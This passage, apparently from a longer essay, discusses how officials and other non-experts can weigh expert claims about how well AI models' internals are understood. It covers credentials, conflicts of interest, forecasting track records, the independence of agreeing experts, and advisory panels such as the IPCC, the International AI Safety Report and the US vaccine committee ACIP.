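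The signatures would have reassured an official. They impressed even McNamara, an engineer who had worked with open-source software for 25 years. In *Open Source AI* (2023), he described the signatories as "esteemed AI researchers and industry visionaries". An official who went by credentials alone would have trusted a Turing Award winner over almost anyone who might contradict him. Anderson's ranking does a little better because it takes into account how close each person's work is to the question. LeCun is an AI expert of the highest rank, but he wasn't known for interpretability research, and neither Carmack nor Cowen worked in the field. But the official would have had to know that interpretability was a separate field to notice this.

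The number of signatures added little evidence, because the signatories of a joint letter may not have checked each sentence independently. Carmack's admission confirms that at least one of them hadn't. He was no follower of a guru, but his signature provided about as much evidence for this sentence as a follower's would have, because he would have signed whether the sentence was true or false. The official couldn't have known that about Carmack, but could have known that people often sign open letters because they support the general cause.

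Anderson's responsiveness test would not have helped that afternoon, because the rebuttals, the admissions and the apparent failure to correct the record all came later. They are relevant to how far an official should trust the firm's next claim about AI internals.

At the time, the outward signs gave an official good reason to ask about the claim, but not enough to reject it. A call to an interpretability researcher would have settled the matter. If Nanda is right that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known better, calling one at a nearby university might have been enough.

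### The same checks on a claim from the other side

Yudkowsky and Soares make an equally bold claim in the opposite direction. They write that all interpretability work so far has achieved "not even one-thousandth" of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had of their chess program. They say this is "not a calculated figure" but stand by it. The figure is separate from their guess about how far the field has come towards what the big problems in AI require. A headline saying that experts understand less than a thousandth of AI would omit both the comparison with Deep Blue and the disclaimer.

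Their claim is better argued than the letter's. They explain what full understanding of a program would look like and describe evidence on the other side, including the Transluce demonstration that Yudkowsky applauded. They also say that the number is not a measurement, which counts in favour of their honesty. But their reasons support only the general view that understanding is very limited, and would support a figure of one hundredth equally well.

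The agreement they cite has the same limitation. They quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on sparse autoencoders, as saying it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". They add that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar admissions. These companies compete, so their leaders are probably not just repeating an agreed message. But none of these people endorsed the figure of one-thousandth. Hilton's estimate is lower still, but it may measure something else.

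Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares is an interpretability researcher, so their credentials are weaker than Gao's or Nanda's. In Goldman's strong sense, an expert knows a great many truths about a field's main questions. In his weaker sense, an expert may know the evidence well and know what the leading researchers make of it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a reasonable claim to expertise in the weaker sense, which makes them useful guides to the debate but doesn't give their own estimates much authority.

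A careful journalist could therefore report, based on the specialists they quote, that nobody can fully explain how leading models work. The journalist should either leave out the fraction or describe it as the authors' guess.

### Interests on both sides

People on both sides of the debate over whether AI models are understood have a stake in the answer. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that some organisations may have an interest in emphasising risk and others in downplaying it.

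People who invest in AI or sell it gain if officials believe that models are well understood. Customers in medicine or finance are more likely to buy a product whose workings seem to be known, and legislators have less reason to restrict it. Companies that publish their weights also benefit because giving everyone a model seems safer if anyone can look inside it and understand what is there.

Claims of ignorance can also be profitable. The Press Herald reported in the week after Biden's order that many investors and smaller companies saw the largest developers' support for regulation as a ploy to lock in their lead. On this view, public alarm about opaque models benefits companies that can afford to comply with strict rules, because their smaller rivals can't. Salvaggio suspects that mystery also helps companies excuse defects in their products. Advocacy groups that warn about AI need donations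 and attention. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and say they have received more philanthropic money than many. Critics of the industry also have reputations and readers to keep.

Interpretability researchers have a more complicated interest. To attract funding, they have reason to say both that models are poorly understood, so more research is needed, and that their methods are working, so the money should go to them. The best case for a grant is that little is known now but much could be known soon. Amodei's essay takes roughly this position, which doesn't make it wrong. The sums are small by the industry's standards, but they still matter a great deal to researchers whose salaries depend on them. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability received about one dollar for every 10,000 spent on making AI more capable.

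Some interests are hard for a non-expert to see. The Lords committee noted reports that large technology companies were funding the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI policy. A member of Congress who asks an adviser to assess a company's claim should therefore find out who pays the adviser.

Asking what a particular statement does for the person making it is more useful than distrusting anyone with an interest, because there are interests on every side and that rule would leave nobody to listen to. When Nanda's team announced that sparse autoencoders had disappointed them, they cast doubt on a method they had spent much of a year on. Casado's admission undercut an argument his own firm had made to two governments. Both statements deserve more trust than if they had helped the speaker. The test is less clear when a company says it doesn't understand its own product, because that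 admission may put off customers but may also attract research funding or encourage rules that hurt competitors.

### Track records that have come due

If Goldman is right that track records are the best evidence, a non-expert should want to know how AI experts' predictions have turned out. Some of their predictions about the pace of AI progress can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for AI experts, experts on other risks and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. One question was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The experts put the probability at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

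A single surprise proves little, because even if a forecaster's probabilities are sound, events rated at 8.6 percent should happen about once in 12 cases, and events rated at 2.3 percent about once in 43. But when the institute reviewed the results in 2025, it found that both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI tests, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. The experts had come closer than the superforecasters, so their knowledge helped somewhat. People who did well on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about AI in the long term, so the results don't favour either view.

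Yudkowsky had put the chance of the Olympiad result at 16 percent or more, which was closer than either group's forecast. This is slight evidence that he is good at forecasting what AI can do, but it is hardly any evidence about how well researchers understand the inside of a model, because someone could predict the result without knowing how the system would solve a single problem.

Too few predictions about AI internals have been scored for non-experts to rank specialists by them. Nanda's team reported that its own prediction about sparse autoencoders had failed, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict on the field has proved too harsh. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether Anthropic has met its goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027, but only if the company defines "reliably" and "most."

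### Dissenters with excellent credentials

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several people with impressive qualifications spread false claims about the vaccines, which is a serious objection to relying on outward signs. *Misplaced trust in expertise* discusses three of them: Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine; Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on mRNA, the technology behind some of the vaccines; and Judy Mikovits, a former research director with a doctorate in biochemistry. Many of the people who were misled had looked for an expert and chosen an unreliable one, rather than rejecting expertise. In US surveys, the share of adults with a good deal of confidence in scientists was about the same in 2021 (77 percent) as in 2016 (76 percent).

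The paper distinguishes three kinds of unreliable source. Fake experts lack the knowledge they claim, like Del Bigtree, a television producer with no medical training who became a prominent opponent of vaccines. Epistemic trespassers are experts in one subject who speak with authority about another. Rogue experts have the relevant knowledge but systematically give unreliable advice. Checking credentials is enough to identify Bigtree, and Anderson's ranking by closeness to the question identifies most trespassers. Neither check works well against rogue experts. Malone had worked on the technology he was criticising, and a Nobel Prize is about as good a track record as a scientist can have. The paper suggests that rogue experts may be the most dangerous of the three because they are hard to identify this way.

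On the paper's account, reliable experts have adequate reasons by the standards of their field and express only as much confidence as those reasons justify. They can still be wrong. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars. They were an optical illusion, but his conclusion was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell took the same observations as evidence of irrigation works built by intelligent Martians, and trained astronomers of his day recognised that he had no good grounds for this.

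A non-expert can notice whether a claim about AI is presented as a hypothesis or as an established fact without following the science. Cammarata may be wrong about neurons, but he offered his idea as a working hypothesis, while the Andreessen Horowitz letter presented a falsehood as an established fact. A skilful deceiver could learn to sound cautious, though. LeCun signed the letter, but one signature is not a pattern of unreliable advice, so it doesn't make him a rogue expert.

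The vaccine dissenters lacked credibility because the great majority of researchers in their own fields had examined their claims and rejected them. A non-expert could not have learned this from Malone's career alone, but could have found it out in an afternoon by asking what other vaccine researchers thought.

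## Following the agreement of specialists

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is a mathematical argument for the advice to ask what other researchers think. It concerns a group that votes on a question with one correct answer. As Dellsén explains in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, the theorem assumes that each member is more likely than not to be right and that the members reach their answers independently. The larger such a group is, the more likely its majority is to be right. If each specialist is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right 78 percent of the time in a group of three and 94 percent of the time in a group of thirteen. A non-expert who picked one of the thirteen at random would be right only 70 percent of the time.

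*Trusting Expert Consensus* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who holds that experts "deserve the benefit of the doubt" and that the burden of proof falls on anyone who questions their consensus. Caplan sometimes rejects the majority view in his own profession, but he can examine the economics himself. A legislator who can't examine the research on AI models can't meet that burden, and so has a stronger reason than Caplan to go along with the majority.

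### What each agreeing specialist adds

How strongly specialists' agreement supports a claim depends largely on whether they judged independently. Suppose a non-expert has no idea whether a certain test can detect deception in a certain model, so the odds of "yes" start at 1 to 1. A specialist who is right 70 percent of the time says yes. She would say yes 70 percent of the time if the test could detect deception and 30 percent of the time if it couldn't, so her answer multiplies the odds by 70/30, or 7/3. A "no" from an equally reliable specialist divides the odds by 7/3. If ten such specialists say yes and three say no, all judging independently, the odds of "yes" are (7/3)^10 ÷ (7/3)^3 = (7/3)^7, or about 377 to 1.

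Now suppose that nine of the ten repeated what the tenth told them. A journalist who counted heads would still report ten to three, but there is only one independent opinion against three. The odds that the ten are right are 7/3 ÷ (7/3)^3 = 9/49, a probability of about 16 percent.

Goldman gives the general rule. Once one expert has said yes, a second expert's yes multiplies the odds by the following ratio:

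P(second says yes | first says yes, and "yes" is correct) ÷ P(second says yes | first says yes, and "yes" is wrong)

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong. A guru's slavish follower agrees with him with probability 1 whether he is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds that he is right. The same is true of a less devoted follower who repeats the guru's opinion 40 percent of the time, whether it is true or false.

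She can meet this condition without working in isolation, either by running her own experiment or by checking the first expert's reasons for flaws he had missed and finding none. Suppose each of the nine had separately checked the tenth's work, and would agree with it 95 percent of the time if it were right and 80 percent of the time if it were wrong. Each agreement would then multiply the odds by 95/80, or about 1.19, and all nine together would raise the chance that the ten are right from 16 to about 46 percent. Nine reviewers this lax would together provide slightly less evidence than two independent judges.

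The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may treat them as independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He allows that a novice may be right to side with the majority when nearly all experts agree, but he thinks that closer splits are far more common and that counting experts often can't settle them. For example, if six independent specialists disagree with five others, the six are 70 percent likely to be right. If two of the six copied another of the six, the figure drops to 30 percent.

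### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that a follower's agreement never counts, and defends, with qualifications, siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of a weather forecaster. People who know no meteorology may believe a forecaster because her past forecasts have come true. They may be good judges of forecasters even though they would forecast poorly themselves. When they repeat her forecast, a newcomer learns that they consider her reliable, and so has more reason to believe the forecast. On this view, Goldman's calculation wrongly treats the newcomer's opinion of the forecaster as fixed.

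The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a similar point, and Barnett's reply to her in *Belief Dependence* also applies to Coady. Barnett asks whether an outsider could have been certain beforehand that the second person would agree with the first. If so, the agreement adds nothing. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after checking that she is good at logic. An outsider can learn from the matching answers that Beth passed Chad's check, but one who already knew this learns nothing more. Chad's good opinion of Beth would have been worth just as much if he had been ill on the day of the exam and copied nothing.

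Coady is therefore right that followers can add evidence, but it is limited evidence about their leader's reliability. Suppose the nine followers' trust convinces the non-expert that the tenth specialist is right 90 percent of the time instead of 70. The specialist's answer then multiplies the odds in its favor by 9, and the chance that she is right against three independent opponents rises from 16 to about 41 percent. If 90 percent is her true reliability, a thousand more followers should not raise that chance any further. An AI researcher's followers also have less evidence of her reliability than a weather forecaster's followers have of his. Anyone can check whether it rained, but few predictions about AI internals can be checked yet, so the researcher's followers may be relying on her job title.

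### Shared methods, models and employers

Even the judgments of people who have never met may not be independent if they use the same method. Barnett imagines one person who judges a chicken's sex from its head movements and millions who judge it from its strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person says a bird is female and the millions say it is male, the bird is equally likely to be either. The millions' answers count as only one because they all applied the same method to the same bird.

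Interpretability researchers may be in a similar position. If Cammarata is right that weak tools and flawed early models misled the field about neurons, then many specialists agreed because they had used similar tools on similar models.

Limited access to models can have the same effect. Researchers outside AI companies can usually examine only models with public weights, so many of them are likely to study the same few. If five university groups find the same structure in one public model, they have good evidence that this model has it, but much weaker evidence that Claude or GPT-6 does.

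Colleagues at one company may see the same unpublished results, and they share a stake in the company's success. When ten of them sign an announcement, a non-expert should treat it as closer to one opinion than ten. Agreement between rival companies is usually better evidence. Google DeepMind's change of course may have influenced Anthropic's a year later, but the two teams stressed different reasons, which suggests that Anthropic's team made its decision at least partly independently.

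A non-expert can't measure these connections but can ask which model each specialist examined, what method they used, and whether they had seen each other's results first. Dellsén describes how a doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, whatever she believes privately. An official could ask specialists to do the same.

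Dellsén also proves that such answers are useful. The proof assumes two groups of experts that are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true, and whose members are individually just as likely to accept it. If the members of one group influence each other more, that group will agree on the claim more often overall. The extra agreement must occur when the claim is false, so agreement in the more independent group is a better sign of truth. However, experts who don't defer to each other may take longer to agree, or agree on less.

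### Who counts as a specialist

Anyone who wants to count opinions must first decide whose to include. *What do experts know* points out that people who have taken a college chemistry course know more chemistry than most people but aren't chemistry experts. Similarly, most AI researchers know far more than a legislator about how to train a model, but few have studied what training produces inside it. If Yudkowsky and Soares have guessed the number of these specialists correctly, a random sample of a thousand AI researchers would include about one.

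The other 999 would mostly be passing on what they had heard. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, modeled this situation mathematically. Each scientist in the model tests one pill. Scientists who test the same pill share their data, but they can tell others only whether they think it works. He found that miscommunication, and how much scientists talk to people outside their field, can strongly affect the reliability of rules such as believing what most experts appear to believe. An AI engineer who comments on interpretability is often like one of these scientists reporting on someone else's pill.

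Which specialists count also depends on which of the six levels of understanding a claim concerns. Any competent machine-learning engineer can confirm that developers know how they trained a model and can read its weights. Interpretability researchers are the people to ask about what a part of the model does or what caused an output. People who design black-box tests also have relevant knowledge about whether a test would detect a named danger. For claims that a danger is absent, the group should also include researchers, such as those at the Alignment Research Center, who try to estimate the probability of very rare failures.

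Counting only interpretability researchers would create a different bias. People who think the research is hopeless seldom make a career of it, so a poll of the field would probably include too few sceptics. Hendrycks, for example, criticised the attempt to explain models from their neurons upwards before Google DeepMind's team moved away from it. A fair count would include critics who have examined the research closely, even if they don't do it themselves.

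### What two studies of expert disagreement measured

A survey's results can depend heavily on who is in the sample. In February 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported the answers of 111 AI experts. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 66 percent of those who replied were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

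Respondents slightly agreed, on average, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, rating the statement 3.13. Academics gave it 3.27, but safety researchers gave it 1.57. If the sample had been half academics and half safety researchers, the average would have been 2.42, and a journalist could have reported that experts reject the statement.

Field also found that the least worried respondents tended to know the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The link between worry and knowledge might mean that worried experts are better informed, but people may also study the subject because they are already worried. There were only about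 ten safety researchers, and most had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, so they were hardly independent of each other.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what kinds of claims divide experts. They used AI models to extract arguments about AI's risks from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast and to sort the arguments' premises into present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers resolved the others.

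In the debate about existential risk, about 39 percent of the premises were about present facts, but only 19 percent of the root disagreements were. Another 40 percent of the root disagreements were about causal beliefs, and 26 percent were about forecasts. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Disagreements about AI companions were more often about values and definitions, such as what counts as real human connection, but there were too few arguments to rule out chance. The podcast's guests are also not a representative sample of AI experts. For example, one of the pessimists about jobs was the investor Ray Dalio.

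Neither study measured how well experts think anyone understands the internals of AI models. Field's statements covered matters such as the dangers of future AI and whether people could switch it off, and Koçak and colleagues compared arguments about existential risk, jobs and relationships. An official therefore can't use either study as evidence of whether experts think models are understood.

The five kinds of premises are still useful for sorting disputes about internals. Whether models are "understood" is partly a matter of definition. Amodei's five-to-ten-year bet on interpretability is a forecast. Whether a tool that catches six dangerous tendencies out of ten is good enough depends partly on values. A survey that asked only whether experts understand AI would mix these together. A more informative survey would ask whether researchers can trace the cause of most outputs of a leading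 model today, and whether they can show that a particular danger is absent.

### What specialists agree on

The joint paper on open problems by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues provides some evidence that specialists agree much about AI internals remains unexplained. It has the weaknesses of any joint statement, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues have an interest in stressing how much research is left to do.

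But people with different interests accept the main point, including Casado, whose firm had claimed the opposite, and Salvaggio, who thinks companies exaggerate the mystery. By Barnett's test, their agreement is stronger evidence than another interpretability researcher's would be, because an outsider would have found it harder to predict.

A non-expert can therefore rely on a narrow consensus that researchers understand some parts of some models and that nobody has a full account of any leading one. Specialists have no comparable agreement on what fraction of a model researchers understand, how soon they will understand much more, or which methods they should use. The three specialists who expressed doubts about Cammarata's essay, for instance, are too few to show what the field thinks of it. To decide how much weight to give their agreement, a legislator would have to find out what each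 had examined and who had influenced them, which is a lot of work for one office.

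## Relying on expert panels instead of choosing between experts

Even an office with plenty of time might choose badly between experts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that using outward signs of expertise well takes a good deal of expertise, which non-experts by definition lack.

### Levy's objection to outward signs

His argument runs roughly as follows:

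1. In a long dispute, both sides display the signs. Climate sceptics have had fluent debaters, supporters with doctorates and an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Each side says that money has corrupted the other.
2. A non-expert therefore has to work out which signs are misleading. Are the specialists who agree with each other independent enough? Does a research grant distort judgement as much as an oil company's fee?
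3. Only someone who knows the field can answer these questions.
4. Experts who pass judgement on a field outside their own are usually unreliable, and a non-expert knows even less than they do.
5. A non-expert who uses the signs to settle a live dispute should therefore not trust the result.

The third step matters most, and Levy supports it with the example of independence. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without having tested it, and may dismiss a line of research because her colleagues have abandoned it. Science couldn't function without such deference, but the right amount differs from field to field, so an outsider who hears that specialists "all copy each other" can't tell whether this is groupthink or normal practice. An official who asks interpretability researchers which models and methods they used has the same difficulty, and may get accurate answers but still not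 know how much the overlap matters.

Levy thinks that people use signs of expertise to extend trust they already have, and he doesn't conclude that trusting experts is irrational. Someone who trusts a university trusts the people it employs. A Fox News viewer and a New York Times reader both accept an outlet's description of its guest as an expert without checking the guest's record. The audience can gain knowledge if the outlet chooses its experts well, but a reminder to look at credentials won't help much if it chooses badly, because the audience will look for credentials from institutions it already trusts.

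Levy therefore directs most of his advice at institutions and little at non-experts. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, trade associations, stock exchanges and new laws partly replaced personal reputation. Levy wants similar institutions for information, to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make real experts easier to notice than charlatans. He admits that governments or companies could abuse such power. Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield objected that his approach requires uncritical deference to apparent experts. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) replied that they had badly misread him.

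A better reply to Levy is that his argument mostly concerns disputes that have lasted for years. He says that a track record that could settle such a dispute would usually have done so already. But officials also have to deal with new claims that nobody has checked, such as the one in the Andreessen Horowitz letter, where the signs only had to prompt a phone call. The fifth step of his argument is also too strong. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time is unreliable, but her opinion still moves even odds to 3 to 2. Levy's objection is stronger against anyone who hopes to settle the argument between Cammarata and Hilton by comparing their careers.

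### Guerrero's experts with something to gain

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero worries about experts' honesty as well as their competence. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, he notes that philosophers who study testimony usually imagine a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to lie. Many experts do have a reason. A doctor may want a patient to believe that a bad outcome was nobody's fault, and a scientist may want a grant.

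Suppose a company's scientist correctly tells a senator that a model has no hidden goals. If she would have said so even if the model had them, the senator's belief is true only by luck. Guerrero follows philosophers who hold that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Since a non-expert can't tell when an expert with a stake in the answer is being honest, Guerrero concludes that such an expert's word alone provides neither knowledge nor a justified belief.

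The non-expert may then need to judge whether a person is an expert, whether she is more expert than her rival, whether she believes what she is saying, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Guerrero thinks the usual checks answer only some of these questions. A doctorate is evidence of expertise but not much evidence of sincerity. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't show that the speaker is an expert, and people often know about the conflict already, as when a salesperson wants a sale. A good record of predictions needs to be accompanied by a record of honest conduct, and non-experts can seldom find both.

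Institutions can sometimes give experts an incentive to be right. Guerrero recalls that the Chinese airline officials responsible for fixing the millennium bug were flying on one of their own planes when the year 2000 began. Such an incentive works only when everyone can see whether the expert has failed.

His main proposal is a public database of experts' qualifications, successes and failures, and any evidence of dishonesty, such as faked data or claims repeated after a refutation. Other people could confirm or contest entries under their own names, and a neutral organisation would run the database. Courts, legislatures and journalists could then draw experts from it at random instead of picking those who suit them. If 80 percent of a large field held some view, usually between 72 and 88 of a hundred randomly chosen experts would hold it, which is close enough to show whether a witness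 at a hearing is an outlier.

Guerrero arguably overstates how unreliable testimony is when it comes from people with a stake in the outcome. How easily a speaker could have said something false depends on who is listening. A scientist who makes a claim at a public hearing, where rival companies' specialists can contradict her, risks more by saying something false than one who privately assures a senator. His database also has weaknesses, some of which he admits. It needs funding that doesn't corrupt it, and random selection can't correct a bias that the whole field shares. A hundred specialists answering from memory may also know less about a question than ten who have spent a year reading the research.

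An expert panel is a standing body that reviews published research and reports what is known. Its members can read the studies, question the researchers and notice when five papers examined the same model. Non-experts can then judge one institution over many years instead of a new set of speakers each time. Levy would object that someone still has to decide which panel to trust. But some questions about a panel are easier to answer than questions about its subject. An official who knows nothing about neural networks can still find out who appoints the members and whether a government can delete a sentence from the panel's report.

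### How the IPCC reaches a finding

The best-known model for an expert panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, which assesses existing research and does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. The bureau chose 234 authors for the 2021 report on the physical science.

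Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments review the second. The 2021 report drew about 78,000 comments. The authors have to consider each comment, review editors check that they have, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the replies. The authors also rate their confidence in the main findings, using terms such as "very likely" that stand for stated ranges of probability.

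Governments then meet to approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. They need consensus, but the authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments accept the long report as a whole, without line-by-line edits. A government that can't agree may ask the IPCC to record its view. The authors are also supposed to describe scientific disagreements in the chapters.

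In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which depended on oil, resisted a sentence blaming humans for some of the warming. After a long argument over the adjective "discernible", the governments agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Their agreement made the sentence more credible to outsiders because some of them would have preferred the opposite finding. An official deciding whether to believe a panel should check whether its conclusions were endorsed by members who would have preferred different ones.

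Government approval can also keep important material out of an IPCC summary, though what the summary does include is usually reliable. In 2014 governments removed charts showing emissions by country income group, a sensitive subject in treaty negotiations. The material stayed in the underlying report. The process is also slow. The two most recent reports on the physical science came out eight years apart, and a review of AI internals on that schedule would be out of date long before it appeared.

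### Three panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an IPCC report on AI, but governments have much less control over it. Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park asked for it. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to the sustainable-development think tank IISD, and the UK AI Security Institute provided the secretariat. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. More than 100 experts contributed, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that they "had full discretion" over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but this panel gave only technical feedback (Bengio, 2026).

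Governments therefore can't strike out sentences they dislike, but they haven't endorsed the findings either. The arrangement also gives the chair more influence than any IPCC author has. Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether a different chair would have written a different report. The best way to judge this is to look at how the report treats people who disagree with him. The January 2025 edition described a wide range of expert opinion on whether humans might lose control of AI, from implausible to likely, but didn't say who held which view.

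That edition also concluded that developers still understood little about how their general-purpose models work internally, which made failures harder to predict and fix. This agrees with the narrow consensus among specialists, so a legislator could cite it without choosing between them. The report is also updated more often than the IPCC's assessments. The experts published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, before the next full edition in February 2026.

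The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, from a list the Secretary-General drew up after an open call. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, objected. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their job is to summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do, and they cannot force companies to hand over anything.

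The EU's scientific panel is the only one of the three that has a way to obtain companies' private information. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a reasoned alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission may then evaluate the model. The panel's main task is to advise the AI Office, so it isn't designed to give the public regular reports on how well anyone understands AI models.

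A panel like this is only as good as the research it reads. Climate scientists have thousands of published studies and many separate sets of measurements, whereas much of the research on the internals of leading models comes from the companies that own them. The Safety Report's experts can compare the papers and note what is missing, but they can't repeat the experiments. Checking the companies' claims requires a different body that examines the models directly.

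### Advice for legislatures

International reports seldom answer the specific question a committee has to vote on next month. The US Congress once had its own body for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it. A congressional committee would request a study, and the staff would assemble an advisory panel that included people with opposing interests. The final report explained the technology and set out several policies with their likely consequences, but didn't recommend one. The office produced about 750 reports and other studies.

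Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Republicans had just won control of both chambers and promised to cut the legislature's own spending, and the office, which cost a little over $20 million a year, was easy to cut. Some members complained that its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plan in the 1980s. The even balance between the parties on the office's governing board had helped to make its reports credible, but didn't prevent its closure once one party had the votes. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, and since 2019 a team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has done some of the same work.

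In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz first described a science court, a more combative approach in which specialists on each side of a factual dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the answer. They would publish a ruling on the facts alone and leave the policy to elected officials. In 1976, a presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea.

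Nobody set up a permanent science court. Critics doubted that judges could separate facts from values, and feared that an official ruling would give uncertain findings too much authority. In the late 1970s, Minnesota's governor offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line, but the two sides couldn't agree on what it should decide. The companies behind the line were willing to argue about its health effects, while the farmers also wanted to know why it had to cross their land.

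A science court for AI would have the same trouble as a survey if someone asked it whether models are "understood", so it would also need a narrower question. Cross-examination could then quickly expose a claim as weak as the one in the Andreessen Horowitz letter. But Levy's argument counts against Kantrowitz's judges, because they would be ruling on a field that is not their own. Judges who are more independent of interpretability research are likely to know less about it.

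### The vaccine committee

The case for panels so far depends on a panel staying much as it was when people learned to trust it. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which dates from 1964, did not stay that way. Its procedure had been about as good as a non-expert could ask for. As IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) explains, working groups reviewed the evidence, and members discussed it and voted in public. They sent their recommendations to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose decisions affect which vaccines insurers cover.

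In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the committee and chose their replacements, saying that conflicts of interest had compromised the old committee. The new committee voted to weaken the advice that every newborn should receive a hepatitis B vaccine. In January 2026 the government cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, according to *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation.

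Other bodies began issuing rival advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) kept recommending the vaccines that the CDC had dropped, and AJMC, a health-care journal, reported that twelve other national health organisations had endorsed the AAP's schedule. By May 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C., relied on sources other than the federal government for at least some childhood vaccine recommendations, according to KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026).

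The AAP and other medical groups also sued. In March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked 13 of the new members, finding that Kennedy had ignored a law requiring balanced committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He also blocked the January cuts and set aside the new committee's votes. The committee hadn't met since the ruling, Raymond (2026) reported in October in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The government had appealed only the part of the ruling about the members, and some of the appeals judges doubted that Murphy had explained that part properly.

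### Whom the public trusted

*One Year In* (2026), a national poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that the share of adults who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77 percent in spring 2025 to 50 percent a year later. Trust fell less for state health departments, from 80 to 66 percent, and for local ones, from 82 to 70 percent.

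In two polls, far more people sided with the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) than with the CDC on childhood vaccines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whose advice people would accept if the two disagreed about giving newborns the hepatitis B vaccine, and 42 percent chose the AAP and 11 percent the CDC. Nearly half chose neither, with 32 percent unsure and 16 percent saying they would reject both. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026) reports an Axios/Ipsos poll about childhood vaccines more generally, in which 35 percent had more confidence in the AAP and 8 percent in the CDC.

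Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg center, welcomed a similar shift in late 2025. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it showed "the public intelligence is real", because people had noticed that the CDC was changing its statements and had turned elsewhere. If she is right, non-experts can do more than Levy thinks.

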